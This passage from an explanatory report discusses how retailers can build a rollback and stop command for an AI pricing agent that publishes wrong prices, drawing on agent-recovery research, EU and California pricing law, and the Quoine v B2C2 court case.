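Suppose the retailer sends 40,000 prices to the marketplace, which accepts 36,000 and rejects 4,000. No design can rule this out. In *Atomix*, which describes a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note that software on the retailer's side cannot guarantee that changes to several outside systems will either all take effect or all fail. They write about agents' tools in general, and a marketplace is one such outside system. If one change succeeds and a later one keeps failing, Atomix labels the result a partial commit and reports it to the operator.

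The command has to leave the 36,000 accepted prices in place, since they are correct, and retry the other 4,000 at a pace the marketplace allows. It also takes off sale any offer that is still well below its approved price and gives a person a list of what remains.

The 90% figure is a poor measure of how much damage is left. Only 1,500 products had wrong prices in this example, and the marketplace already had the submitted price for the other 38,500. All 1,500 could plausibly be among the 4,000 rejections, because a marketplace that guards against pricing errors may reject abrupt changes, and the correction from $4 to $40 is a tenfold increase. The useful measure is the share of wrong prices that the read-back check has confirmed are right again.

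The retailer's own hard limits can block the correction in the same way. A limit on daily price changes would stop the kettle's return to $40. A minimum price based on cost could also stop it. If the supplier's file had wrongly listed the kettle's cost as $280, the agent would have charged $400, and a rule against selling below cost would now reject $40. The approved prices passed the limits when somebody accepted them, so during a rollback the limits should report a breach without blocking the price. Staff can look afterwards for products whose costs have really risen.

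The rate of partial failure in retail is unknown, but tests on language-model agents suggest that clean recovery is hard. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent simulated retail customer-service tasks and made 30% of its tool calls fail in some way. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors such as duplicate orders. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps worked for 16 of 30, and six other methods worked for 0% to 7%. The failure rate was deliberately extreme, and some of the unsuccessful tasks may have been too hard for the model anyway. Still, a retailer should plan for someone to fix by hand whatever the rollback misses.

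### What the command must guarantee

The restored state has to be complete. Bevy Commerce's *Revert Price Change*, a help page for a price-rule app on the shop platform Shopify, describes what happens when a merchant ends a sale. The app restores both the price and the "compare-at" price, the higher figure that shops cross out, and it can remove the product's sale tags. If a rollback returned the kettle to $40 but left the other fields alone, the page might advertise a discount that no longer exists. The rollback also has to undo any discount codes the agent has issued, as the office shop in Anthropic's experiment showed.

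The command must also be safe to issue twice, because people will do that in an emergency. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* lists, as a common mistake, lacking the monitoring to tell whether a rollback is needed or has already happened. If the command meant "go back one price set", two employees who pressed the button a minute apart would take the retailer back two sets. The command should name the set to restore, so that a second request for set 212 changes nothing. Each command also needs its own ID, so that the system can recognize duplicates. Otherwise, if the network delivered a copy of the 14:10 command at 17:00, after somebody had released the agent, that copy would stop the agent again.

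The switch must not depend on the agent or on surrounding systems that are likely to fail at the same time. During the AWS outage, many customers had trouble signing in to the management console for about an hour and a half because the sign-in system depended on the database that had failed. AWS engineers also had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery. If a retailer's rollback button is on the shop's ordinary administration page, an outage may take down that page too. The command needs its own login, a copy of the approved price sets in separate storage, and a route to each channel that doesn't pass through the agent or its vendor.

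A backup triggered only by an error message may never start. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. The system instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users. The person on duty needs a sealed emergency login that bypasses the permissions service, in case that service wrongly denies everyone access.

The command still cannot work without the price store, which holds the epoch number and the pointer. If the store fails, the retailer can take products off sale or have the checkout read from a separate copy of the approved prices.

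An employee should be able to set the command's scope to one product, one category, one channel or everything. Otherwise, an employee who finds one kettle mispriced at $4 must either leave that price or reset 39,999 others along with it. The AWS guidance describes the same problem in software releases, where one failure in a bundle of independent changes forces a team to undo them all. Each scope needs its own epoch number, so an agent's write for the kettle on the marketplace must carry the current numbers for the whole catalogue, the marketplace, kitchenware and the kettle. The store rejects the write if any of the four is out of date. Where two restored scopes overlap, the prices from the later command apply.

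A narrow scope can miss some of the wrong prices. The employee at 14:10 knows about the kettle but not the toaster. It therefore makes sense to stop the agent on more products than are restored, for example by stopping it everywhere and restoring only the products of the supplier whose file is wrong. The stop can be wider because it only delays repricing by some hours, whereas restoring replaces prices that may have been fine.

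Finally, the command has to keep a log that the agent can't change. It should record who issued the command and when, which scope and price set they chose, which late writes the price store refused, and when each channel showed the right price again. Without the log, a colleague who arrives during the incident can't tell whether to run the command. The retailer also needs these times to find the orders that customers placed at the wrong price, because some channels take longer to correct than others.

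### Existing tools and recent proposals

Sellers can already buy a tool that does part of this. Pricefy's guide to its repricer, *Restore repriced prices*, describes how a user can open a past repricing run and return one, several or all of the products to their prices before that run. The restoration runs in the background, the user can cancel it, and the tool then reports how many products it restored. The guide warns that a large restoration can take a while and use up some of the seller's quota of messages to the shop platform. The count of restored products is useful, but it doesn't replace a read-back check of the prices customers see.

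Undoing a run can also restore a price that no one approved. If the agent had repriced the kettle to $4 at 14:00 and again at 15:00, undoing the 15:00 run would restore the $4 price set at 14:00. The user has to find the first faulty run, which may take some searching if no one noticed the fault when it began.

Bevy Commerce's app also works from a log of old prices. It can revert only a whole sales rule, which may take several minutes for a shop with tens of thousands of products, and the merchant cannot undo the reversion. The help page tells merchants not to start a reversion again while it is running and warns that the app will overwrite any price they changed by hand during the sale.

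Any rollback can erase legitimate changes made after the fault. Suppose a buyer marks down a discontinued lamp from $60 to $45 at 14:05, five minutes after the faulty run. Restoring the earlier prices would erase that markdown. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared three ways of reversing an agent's change to a text file that somebody else may have edited since. The first restored the saved copy, which recovered the original text exactly but erased the other person's later edits. The second restored the file only if nobody had edited it after the agent. The third merged the two sets of changes, which worked when they were in different paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. The experiment had only 48 observations, on simple files, and did not test edits made during the restoration itself.

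For prices, the equivalent of a paragraph is a product. The command could revert only the prices the agent set and leave the lamp at $45. Whether it should depends on how much the retailer trusts recent manual changes. At 6pm.com, a manual change was the source of the error. The cautious choice is to restore everything in scope and show staff a list of the manual prices the rollback replaced, so they can quickly reinstate the good ones. The lamp would be $15 too expensive for a while, but that is a smaller risk than keeping an unknown number of unchecked prices. Retailers can avoid most of this conflict by recording each accepted manual change in a new approved price set.

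Several proposals from 2026 would have the agent's own software save the earlier state before it acts. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that takes a full snapshot before each destructive action. A user can restore a snapshot with an explicit command, and the agent cannot alter the snapshots. By default, the system keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. Fokou designed it for a personal assistant that handles files. A pricing agent that took one snapshot per price change would reach the 100-snapshot limit before it had repriced one percent of the catalogue. If it took one per hourly run, the snapshots would cover about four days.

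Waghmare and Sufi add that the system must confirm it has saved the earlier state before the agent acts. If the save fails, the action no longer counts as reversible. A pricing agent therefore shouldn't start a run until the store holds an undamaged set of approved prices. They also say that exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record, somebody already has the power to write the old state back without outside help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. A published price stops meeting the last condition once a customer sees it.

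Other systems focus on the agent itself. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent's working context and its environment together to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a memory of the failed attempt. *Planarian* (2026) offers similar snapshots and notes that earlier checkpointing tools can't account for the state of remote services. These methods may help return an agent to a sensible state before its release, but they don't correct the listed price, because the marketplace is a remote service.

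The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback "the rarest capability" among agents that have persistent memory, and finds the reversal of outside effects rarer still. It explains that a system can reverse the consequences of a bad record only if it recorded which actions relied on that record when it took them. This is a reason for the retailer to store the source of the cost with every price. A search for the supplier's file would then list the kettle, the toaster and every other product it had affected.

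A different approach holds back the agent's effects until they pass a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that stages external effects and validates them together before releasing any. Atomix does something similar for irreversible actions, and in one test it released all 500 valid emails and none of 500 invalid ones. For prices, checking the whole run might reveal that 1,500 products had become 90% cheaper, which is stronger evidence of a fault than a large drop in one price. But this delays every price change, and it works only if someone has thought of the right check. It is closer to a hard limit than to a rollback, and it doesn't replace rollback.

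### The danger of a powerful command

A command that can change 40,000 prices in a second is itself a hazard. Somebody might run it by mistake or choose the wrong price set. A dishonest employee could restore the prices from last year's clearance sale and have a friend order at those prices.

The AWS outage shows that protective mechanisms sometimes cause harm. New servers started before their network settings reached them, which sent misleading signals to the system that checks server health. The system kept removing healthy servers and putting them back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which fixed the connection errors. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity the mechanism may remove at once. A retailer that lets software trigger its rollback should likewise cap the number of products the software can restore without human involvement.

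The command accepts only the number of an approved price set, so at worst a user can bring back prices that somebody once accepted. Moving the pointer is also easy to reverse if the store keeps the pointer's earlier position and the changes from before the rollback. Staff who restore the catalogue by accident can return the web shop to its previous prices within minutes, though they would have to honour or cancel any orders placed in between.

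Restoring the newest approved set is much less dangerous than restoring an older one. In most cases, restoring the newest set needlessly just undoes some recent repricing, while an older set may contain sale prices or predate large cost increases. One trained person on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent and restore the newest set at any scope, but restoring an older set should require a second person.

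Requiring two people for every command would protect better against misuse but work worse in an emergency. In Fokou's system, a request for human approval that nobody answers counts as refused after 300 seconds by default. That rule is sensible for an agent's risky actions, but with a rollback it would leave kettles on sale at $4 for five more minutes and then refuse to restore the price. If the retailer wants a second approval for large restorations, the stop should go ahead without it so that the damage doesn't spread while somebody looks for a colleague.

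Before the command runs, the screen can show how many products it will change, the largest price increase and decrease, and how many restored prices are below current cost. An employee who meant to reset the price of one kettle will notice that the command is about to change 40,000 products. The preview has to appear quickly and must not block the command if it fails to load.

Permission to let the agent resume pricing should be separate from permission to stop it, because whoever stopped it may be under pressure to return to normal trading and too ready to believe that the fault is gone. The agent should have neither permission, and it should not be able to create or edit approved price sets, since it might then approve its own mistakes, such as a $4 kettle.

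## Which prices count as the last approved ones, and when are they the wrong ones to restore?

The last approved prices are the newest price set that someone other than the agent has accepted. Nobody can read 40,000 prices, but a category manager can read a list of exceptions that includes every price that has moved more than 10% since the previous set, every price below cost, and every product without a price. If 1% of the catalogue is on that list, she has 400 lines to check.

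A program can also approve a set of prices, provided it checks them against information the agent doesn't use. If the agent reads the supplier's file, the approving program should compare prices with the costs on paid invoices. A program that reads the same file would approve the $4 kettle.

People review poorly when they accept software's proposals in bulk. In Waghmare and Sufi's study of whether people can undo what software tools do, Sufi approved 139 AI-proposed ratings in batches. They report errors among the suggestions, including one that rated a browser tool as having no effect although it could write its output to a file. One reviewer's work doesn't establish a general error rate, but a manager who clicks through 400 lines could easily miss something similar.

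### What an approved price has to record

The retailer has to store the kettle's $40 price with the conditions that made it right. The most important is the kettle's $28 cost, which should be recorded with its source. The record must also include the currency, the tax treatment, any promotion with its start and end dates, and a date after which someone must review the price.

A tax change matters most where the displayed price includes tax. *Directive 98/6/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2022), the consolidated EU law on price indication, defines the selling price as the final price including value-added tax. A retailer that sells a coffee grinder for €119 with 19% tax keeps €100 after tax. If the tax rate rises to 21% and a rollback then restores the €119 price, the retailer keeps €98.35. The directive also generally requires a unit price, such as the price per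 kilogram, beside the selling price. A rollback that restores the price of a 500-gram bag of coffee from €0.60 to €6 must therefore also restore the unit price from €1.20 to €12 per kilogram.

The price before the agent's last run comes with none of this information, and it may contain the same fault. Going back one step can also undo the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. In both trials, an agent saved a version and then a person saved another. Going back one version removed the person's version from the top of the record and left the agent's in place, though the person's file survived on disk.

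### How a fault becomes an approved price

Suppose a program approves all current prices every night unless one has moved more than 20% in a day. The supplier's file then mistakenly lists the kettle's cost as $25 instead of $28. The agent publishes $35.71, a fall of 11%, and the program approves it. Ten days later an accountant notices that the kettle's margin is 22% instead of 30%. By then the ten newest approved sets all contain $35.71, and the most recent set with the $40 price is the eleventh.

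The retailer therefore has to keep each set for longer than it expects any fault to go unnoticed. If it saves one set a night and a fault may take 30 days to surface, it needs at least 31 sets. An ordinary database can hold even 60 sets of 120,000 entries, which make 7.2 million rows.

If the faulty price stayed in every set after it first appeared, staff can find the last correct set among 30 in five checks. They open the middle set, see whether the kettle's price is already wrong, discard half of the sets, and repeat. They should then restore only the kettle and other products with the same faulty cost, because restoring the other 39,000 or so prices would put them ten days out of date for no benefit.

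A waiting period makes automatic approval safer. The program could approve the agent's prices only after they have been in force for a week without a complaint or an unusual margin. The approved prices would then have fewer hidden faults, but they would always be at least a week old. Restoring them would cost almost nothing for a pharmacy that changes a price twice a year, but a retailer that changes it 12 times a week may lose more money from the old prices than it would from the faults.

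### How correct prices go out of date

The simplest way a good price becomes a bad one is that supplier costs rise. If the kettle's cost goes from $28 to $35, the margin at $40 falls from 30% to 12.5%, and at a cost of $42 every sale loses $2. An expiry date catches this only by chance, so a stored cost ceiling is better. For a price P and a minimum margin m, the price remains usable while the cost is at most P × (1 − m). With a 10% minimum margin, the $40 price is usable up to a cost of $36.

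The command could instead recalculate every price from current costs, but it would then publish prices that nobody had approved, possibly using the data that caused the incident. Restoring the $40 price and flagging the kettle for a person to review is slower but usually safer.

A rollback can restore the wrong price when a promotion has just started or ended. Suppose the kettle, ordinarily $40, is on offer at $32 from Friday to Sunday. Rolling back to Sunday's prices on Monday restores $32 after the offer has ended, while rolling back to Thursday's prices on Friday restores $40 when the kettle is advertised at $32. If the record stores the ordinary price and the dated offer separately, the rollback command can restore $40 as the base price and apply the offer only on the right days.

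The third way is that somebody has deliberately changed the price since the approval, like the buyer who marked the discontinued lamp down from $60 to $45. $60 is still a valid approved price, and the lamp's cost hasn't changed, but the buyer has since made a better decision.

### Experiments on restoring files that somebody else has edited

No published experiment seems to test this conflict on retail prices. The closest evidence is Waghmare and Sufi's comparison of three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file. They tried each method in four situations, on four versions of a synthetic file that differed only in character set and line endings. For each method and situation, the result was the same on all four versions.

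| Situation | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original text back | Original text back | Original text back |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Original text back, later edit lost | File left as it was | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Original text back, later edit lost | File left as it was | File left as it was |
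| No copy saved beforehand | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

A three-way merge can separate the agent's change from the later one by comparing the text before the agent's edit, the text just after it, and the current text.

The 48 observations contain far fewer independent findings, because the program does the same thing every time and the last row repeats four cases across three methods. They are also about files, so they apply to prices only by analogy.

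The analogy fails in one important way. Where the table lists the file as unchanged, the agent's mistake also stayed in the file. An editor can fix that mistake later, but customers will keep buying a kettle mispriced at $4 until a manager corrects the price. A rollback method that leaves hard cases to a person therefore has to take the product off sale until that person decides.

The same paper contains a smaller experiment on a database, which resembles a price record more closely. The agent changed a value in one row, and the recovery command put the old value back only if the row still held the agent's value. It restored the old value in both trials with no later changes, and in both trials where somebody had since changed a different row. When somebody had changed the same row, the command left the newer value alone. For the kettle, the equivalent command is "set the price to $40 if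 it is still $4".

In another of the database trials, undoing an agent's creation of a table also deleted a row that somebody had added later, yet the database matched its original state exactly. A read-back check would likewise pass after a rollback that had erased the lamp's markdown.

### A three-way rule for prices

For each product and channel, the retailer can compare the approved price A, the agent's last price L and the current price C.

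1. If C equals A, the price is already right.
2. If C equals L but differs from A, nobody has intervened since the agent's last change, so the command restores A.
3. If C differs from both, somebody or something else has changed the price since. The command keeps C if it passes a check against the cost stored with A. If it fails, the product goes off sale until a person decides.

Suppose the faulty supplier's file also lists a coffee maker at $7 instead of $70, so the agent cuts its price from $100 to $10. At 14:06 a colleague starts a planned 10% offer on it without looking at the price. The lamp comes from another supplier, and the agent had left its price at $60 before the buyer marked it down.

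| Product | Approved (A) | Agent's last (L) | Current (C) | Cost stored with A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | $40 | $4 | $4 | $28 | Restore $40 |
| Lamp | $60 | $60 | $45 | $42 | Keep $45 and tell the buyer |
| Coffee maker | $100 | $10 | $9 | $70 | Take off sale, or restore $100 less 10% |

A later change by a person doesn't prove that a price is good. Without the cost check, the rule would protect the coffee maker's $9 price as a colleague's decision. The check has to use the stored cost of $70, because $9 is above the $7 in the supplier's file. If the record keeps the 10% offer as a separate entry, the command can apply it to the restored $100, which gives $90. This is the nearest equivalent to undoing one edit in a document while keeping a later edit to another paragraph. It isn't possible if the record stores the price only as a single number.

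The rule has to work product by product. If the retailer restored the whole catalogue only when nothing had changed, the lamp alone would block the rollback. Even if each product had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a manual change since the agent's run, the chance of no manual changes among 40,000 products would be about 2%.

The command can also undo a buyer's price change if the agent later overwrites it. Suppose the buyer had marked the lamp down at 13:30 and the agent had then changed the price to $6 at 14:00. The current price would match the agent's last one, so the command would restore $60 instead of the markdown price. The only way to prevent this is to record the markdown as a new approved price at 13:30.

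The rule suits incidents whose cause staff already know. If they don't know the cause, they should restore everything in scope first, then use the rule to decide which manual changes to reinstate.

### Emergency price limits

A restored price can also be illegal. California limits price increases after the President, the Governor or a local authority declares an emergency such as a fire or an earthquake. Section 396 of its Penal Code, which GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026) reproduces with the latest amendments, bars a seller from charging more than 10% above its own price immediately before the declaration. The declaration may set an earlier date for that comparison. The limit covers food, medical supplies, building materials and emergency supplies such as batteries and flashlights, including those sold online. It lasts 30 days unless officials extend it.

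Suppose the retailer approved a flashlight at $30 two weeks ago, and the agent has since lowered it to $20 to match competitors. The Governor declares an emergency on Tuesday. On Wednesday the agent misprices the flashlight at $2, and an employee runs the rollback, which restores the approved $30. That is 50% above Tuesday's price of $20 and exceeds the limit of $22.

Two exceptions in the law could permit the $30 price. A seller that offered an item at a reduced price just before the declaration may calculate from the price it normally charges. But the section doesn't define "normally", and it is hard to say which price is normal when an agent changes it every hour. A seller may also pass on additional costs that its supplier has imposed, if it can prove them, which is another reason to store costs with the approved set. Senate Bill 1365, which the Governor signed on September 30, 2026,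 makes this exception an affirmative defence, so an accused seller has to raise and prove it. GovBuddy expects most bills of that year to take effect on January 1, 2027. The change may matter little to retailers, because the older wording on *Price Gouging*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, already required the seller to provide the proof.

The worst time for a declaration would be during the error. If the flashlight was priced at $2 then, a literal reading of the section caps it at $2.20. The section has no express exception for mistakes, and whether an erroneous price counts as a "reduced price" is a question for a lawyer.

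Penalties reach a year in jail and a $10,000 fine, and the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging* also lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. According to the same page, the listed goods are only examples, and the protection can extend to parts of the state outside the declared area if the emergency raises demand there. The retailer would be unwise to assume that a kettle is exempt or that the limit applies only to customers in one county.

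The retailer should therefore save all prices in force when an emergency begins, and the rollback should restore the approved price or 110% of the saved price, whichever is lower. The rollback can report a breach of the retailer's own hard limits without changing the price, but it should enforce this 110% cap. Someone also has to watch for emergency declarations. The state office lists the Governor's declarations, and the Attorney General refers sellers to each city or county for local ones.

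### The EU's 30-day rule

EU law affects what the retailer may claim about a restored price. Under Article 6a of Directive 98/6/EC, a trader that announces a price reduction must show the prior price, which is the lowest price it applied during at least the 30 days before the reduction. Member states may set different rules for perishable goods, products new to the market and reductions that grow in steps.

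On September 26, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertised percentage reduction must be calculated from the lowest price of the previous 30 days, according to Baker McKenzie's *The CJEU confirms that a price reduction must be calculated* (2024). The case, about the supermarket chain Aldi Süd, involved a 23% markdown on fruit whose reduced price equalled that lowest price, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies rules for calculating price reduction* describes.

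Suppose the retailer also sells the kettle in Ireland, where it normally costs €40 and the agent priced it at €4 for ten minutes on March 1. The directive doesn't prevent a rollback to €40, because raising the price doesn't involve announcing a reduction. On March 10 the retailer wants to advertise "20% off, now €32". Under a literal reading of the directive, the prior price is €4, so there is no reduction to announce. The directive has no exception for mistaken prices. The retailer could argue that it never meant to apply €4, but until a court accepts that, the cautious course is to sell at €32 without mentioning a discount, or to wait until April to advertise one.

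An approved set that includes a discount can go wrong in the same way. If a kettle is listed as "was €40, now €32" and the agent has since sold it at €30 for a day, restoring both prices may produce a false claim. The command should restore the selling price and leave the discount label off until somebody has recalculated the prior price. The approved sets don't include the agent's mistakes, so recalculating it requires a log of every price each channel actually showed. The log may also help if there is an infringement, because under the directive authorities are to consider how long it lasted and what the trader did to repair the damage.

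The Commission proposed a wider reform, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, so the 30-day rule still stands. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026), the proposal would make sellers of dynamically priced tickets for cultural and sports events show people in a virtual queue the current price and the highest possible one. A ticket seller's approved set would then need to include a maximum price as well as the current one.

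### Products without a valid approved price

Some products will have no usable approved price because the retailer added them after the last approval, their approved prices have expired, or their costs have risen above the ceiling. The retailer can then keep their current prices, use their list prices (the manufacturer's recommended retail prices), or take the products off sale.

Holding the current price keeps sales going, but it is reasonable only if the price came from a person or from a source the fault didn't affect. Suppose the kettle had no approved price and staff didn't know whether its current price was $40 or a faulty $4. Each sale would earn $12 at the higher price or lose $24 at the lower one. If demand were the same at both prices, holding the price would be more profitable on average than taking the kettle off sale as long as the chance of a fault was below one in three. But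 cheap goods sell faster, and if customers bought 50 times as many kettles at $4, that chance would have to be below 1%.

The list price is usually too high, so restoring it reduces sales but rarely means selling at a loss. It can still be illegal. In California, if a seller had not priced a product before an emergency, the limit is 50% above cost, so a new flashlight that costs the seller $12 can sell for at most $18, even if the manufacturer recommends more. In the EU, showing the list price as a comparison falls under the rules on unfair commercial practices if it misleads customers, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* explains.

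If only the agent has ever priced a product, the best default is to take it off sale. The retailer then loses only the sales it misses before a person approves a price. For medicines or baby food, though, being unable to buy the product may harm customers, so the retailer should approve an emergency price for those in advance. It can avoid most of the other cases by not letting the agent price a new product until a person has approved its first price.

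## What can a rollback not undo?

A rollback restores the retailer's listed prices, but it cannot reverse what customers, competitors and the agent did while the wrong prices were in force. Suppose customers order 60 kettles during the ten minutes that the web shop lists them at $4. Each kettle costs the retailer $28, so it would lose 60 × $24 = $1,440 if it honoured the orders.

### Effects outside the price record

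The retailer may be able to cancel an accepted order, depending on the law and its terms of sale. Cancelling is much harder after dispatch, as sellers found in 2014 when Amazon couldn't cancel penny orders that had already left its warehouses. In a store, a customer who pays $4 for the kettle at 15:05 takes it away immediately.

Competitors may also react to the wrong price. If a rival's repricer always undercuts this retailer, it might drop its own kettle from $39 to its minimum of $30. The rollback returns the retailer's kettle to $40, but the rival's price stays at $30 until its software next reacts. If the retailer's agent also follows competitors and staff re-enable it before then, it may cut its own price in response to a drop that the retailer's error caused.

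On a marketplace that ranks listings by recent sales, the rush for cheap kettles could raise the listing's rank for a while. Cancelling the orders could lower it if the marketplace penalises cancellations, as Amazon did in 2014. Restoring the price doesn't change the sales or cancellation records, so the seller would have to ask the marketplace to disregard them.

Lost trust is harder to measure. If the retailer cancels orders, some of the affected customers may shop elsewhere, and a customer who paid $40 at 13:50 may feel cheated if they see a price of $4 fifteen minutes later. Zappos spent over $1.6 million honouring orders that its terms allowed it to refuse, presumably because it thought disappointing those customers would cost more.

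### Why a restarted agent may repeat the error

A rule-based agent that uses only current data will price the kettle correctly once the supplier's file is fixed. If an agent learns or keeps notes, the error can still affect its prices after the fix.

A model that trains on past profits can still learn from the error after somebody has corrected the supplier's file. The sales log shows 60 kettles sold in ten minutes at $4, with a recorded cost of $2.80 each, for an apparent profit of $72, or $432 an hour. At $40, the shop normally sells two kettles an hour and earns $24. The model therefore learns that $4 is 18 times as profitable as $40. A model that learns only demand and takes the cost from the corrected file would avoid this mistake, though the rush of sales could still distort its forecasts.

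A language-model agent might have noted at 14:05 that the kettle's cost had fallen to $2.80. *Always-On Agents* warns that an old summary can override fresh evidence if the agent's memory search ranks it higher. Deleting the note may not be enough, because copies can survive in summaries, search indexes and stored prompts. If the agent has summarised its notes as "this supplier has cut its prices by 90%", it may misprice the toaster too. Some memory systems let notes fade instead of deleting them, and the right query can still retrieve a faded note.

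Before releasing the agent, staff therefore need to reset more than its prices:

- They delete the notes it wrote from the faulty data, along with every summary based on them.
- They clear its current working session and unfinished plans, such as a plan to cut the price of other kettles to match.
- They correct the costs in the sales log and exclude the sales at wrong prices from training. If the model has retrained since the fault began, they return to an earlier version.
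- They collect competitors' prices again once rivals have had time to react to the rollback.

This is feasible only if the agent's records show when each note was made and where it came from. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten days, as the kettle's $35.71 price did, staff have to examine ten days of the agent's memory.

Erasing too much of an agent's memory can make it repeat actions that can't be undone. Suppose the agent also handles refunds, and staff restore its memory to its state at 13:59. The memory no longer includes the refunds it gave 20 customers at 14:30, so it may pay them again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to restrict what an agent retries after its memory is restored. A retailer likewise needs a log of completed refunds and messages that the reset doesn't erase.

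### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns something to its earlier state, whereas compensation offsets an effect that remains. Waghmare and Sufi divide agents' actions into five reversibility classes along these lines and suggest how freely an agent may act in each. Their paper doesn't rate pricing actions, so the examples in the table show only one way to apply its definitions.

| Class | Definition | Pricing example | Suggested freedom |
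|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Calculate a price without publishing it | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, whoever is responsible can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Change the central record before any channel shows the price | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Accept an order for one $4 kettle, which the retailer can honour at a loss of $24 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
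| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Dispatch 100 kettles to a reseller who would have to agree to return them | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Email the $4 offer to every customer | Never act alone |

Read strictly, the scheme would forbid pricing agents altogether, because publishing a price deliberately delivers information to outsiders. The scheme puts that in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. It is more useful for a retailer to rate the possible consequences of a wrong price before somebody corrects it. If it has 500 kettles in stock and honours orders at $4, losing $24 on each, it can lose at most 500 × $24 = $12,000. A company that can afford this may treat the risk as compensable and set a budget for it.

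The cost must have a limit, though, and Waghmare and Sufi point out that being able to issue a refund doesn't prove that it does. A customer who gets $4 back may have passed up another shop's sale because she thought she had already bought a kettle.

People may also disagree about which class an action belongs to. Sufi rated 148 tools from the paper's registry with AI assistance, and only 75 of his ratings matched the registry. Of the rest, 67 were stricter and 6 more lenient. The registry classed 31 tools in the sample as restorable, but he gave that rating to only two. Some differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. One coauthor's ratings can't show how often independent reviewers would agree, and the registry is still a draft. Still, two managers could easily differ in the same way over a price that was live for 30 seconds.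 Checking whether anyone ordered at that price would settle part of the disagreement.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes a rollback step that returns the agent to a saved checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each outside effect the agent has had since that checkpoint. The design borrows from the saga pattern, in which programmers divide a long transaction into small ones and pair each with an action that offsets it.

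For a kettle order, the software might charge $4, reserve a kettle, print a shipping label and email a confirmation. To compensate, it would cancel the label, release the kettle and refund the $4. It can't unsend the email, so it would send a correction. Tallam proposes that the company classify actions beforehand as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and require explicit authorisation for non-compensable ones.

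Tallam concedes that compensation becomes difficult when several agents act at once. A refund agent might cancel an order just as a warehouse agent hands the parcel to the carrier. The published tests cover how the design decides whether to allow an action, and Tallam leaves a full trial with a live agent to future work. The rollback step is a reasonable plan, but there is little evidence yet that it works in practice.

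Few agent systems have anything comparable. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works and found some form of rollback in 27, about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include works that only restore an agent's internal memory or undo a half-finished task. According to the survey, the number that can reverse outside effects such as payments is almost certainly lower. The survey covers research on agents with lasting memory, so commercial pricing tools may do better or worse.

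### The law on orders at a mistaken price

A company that reverses automated sales without a legal right may be in breach of contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered such a reversal on a cryptocurrency exchange.

Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. Its quoting program copied prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked a necessary change to this program. The program could then no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trading ether against bitcoin. The remaining orders dwindled over six days.

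On April 19, so few orders were left that the exchange's software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. The offer came from B2C2, another market-maker, whose software used that preset price when it had too little market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. The next day Quoine's chief technical officer noticed the trades, cancelled them and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

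A majority of four judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. The court applied this to Quoine as well as its users and refused to add an unwritten exception for abnormal prices.

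Quoine had also posted a risk statement on its website saying that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The court held that this never became part of the contract, because Quoine hadn't told users that its terms had changed. The clause wouldn't have helped Quoine anyway, since it covered cases where the system produced a value the user hadn't intended, and here both programs had done what their makers intended.

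Quoine's other main argument was that the two customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a fundamental term such as the price makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. But programs made the trades, and no person at B2C2 knew of them when they happened. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended from the time of programming until the trades. B2C2's programmer had chosen the preset price mainly to keep the software running when market data was missing. He didn't know about Quoine's fault and hadn't seriously expected anyone to trade at 10 bitcoin, so the contracts stood.

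The court did overturn a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust for B2C2. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its price had since risen so much that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for later proceedings.

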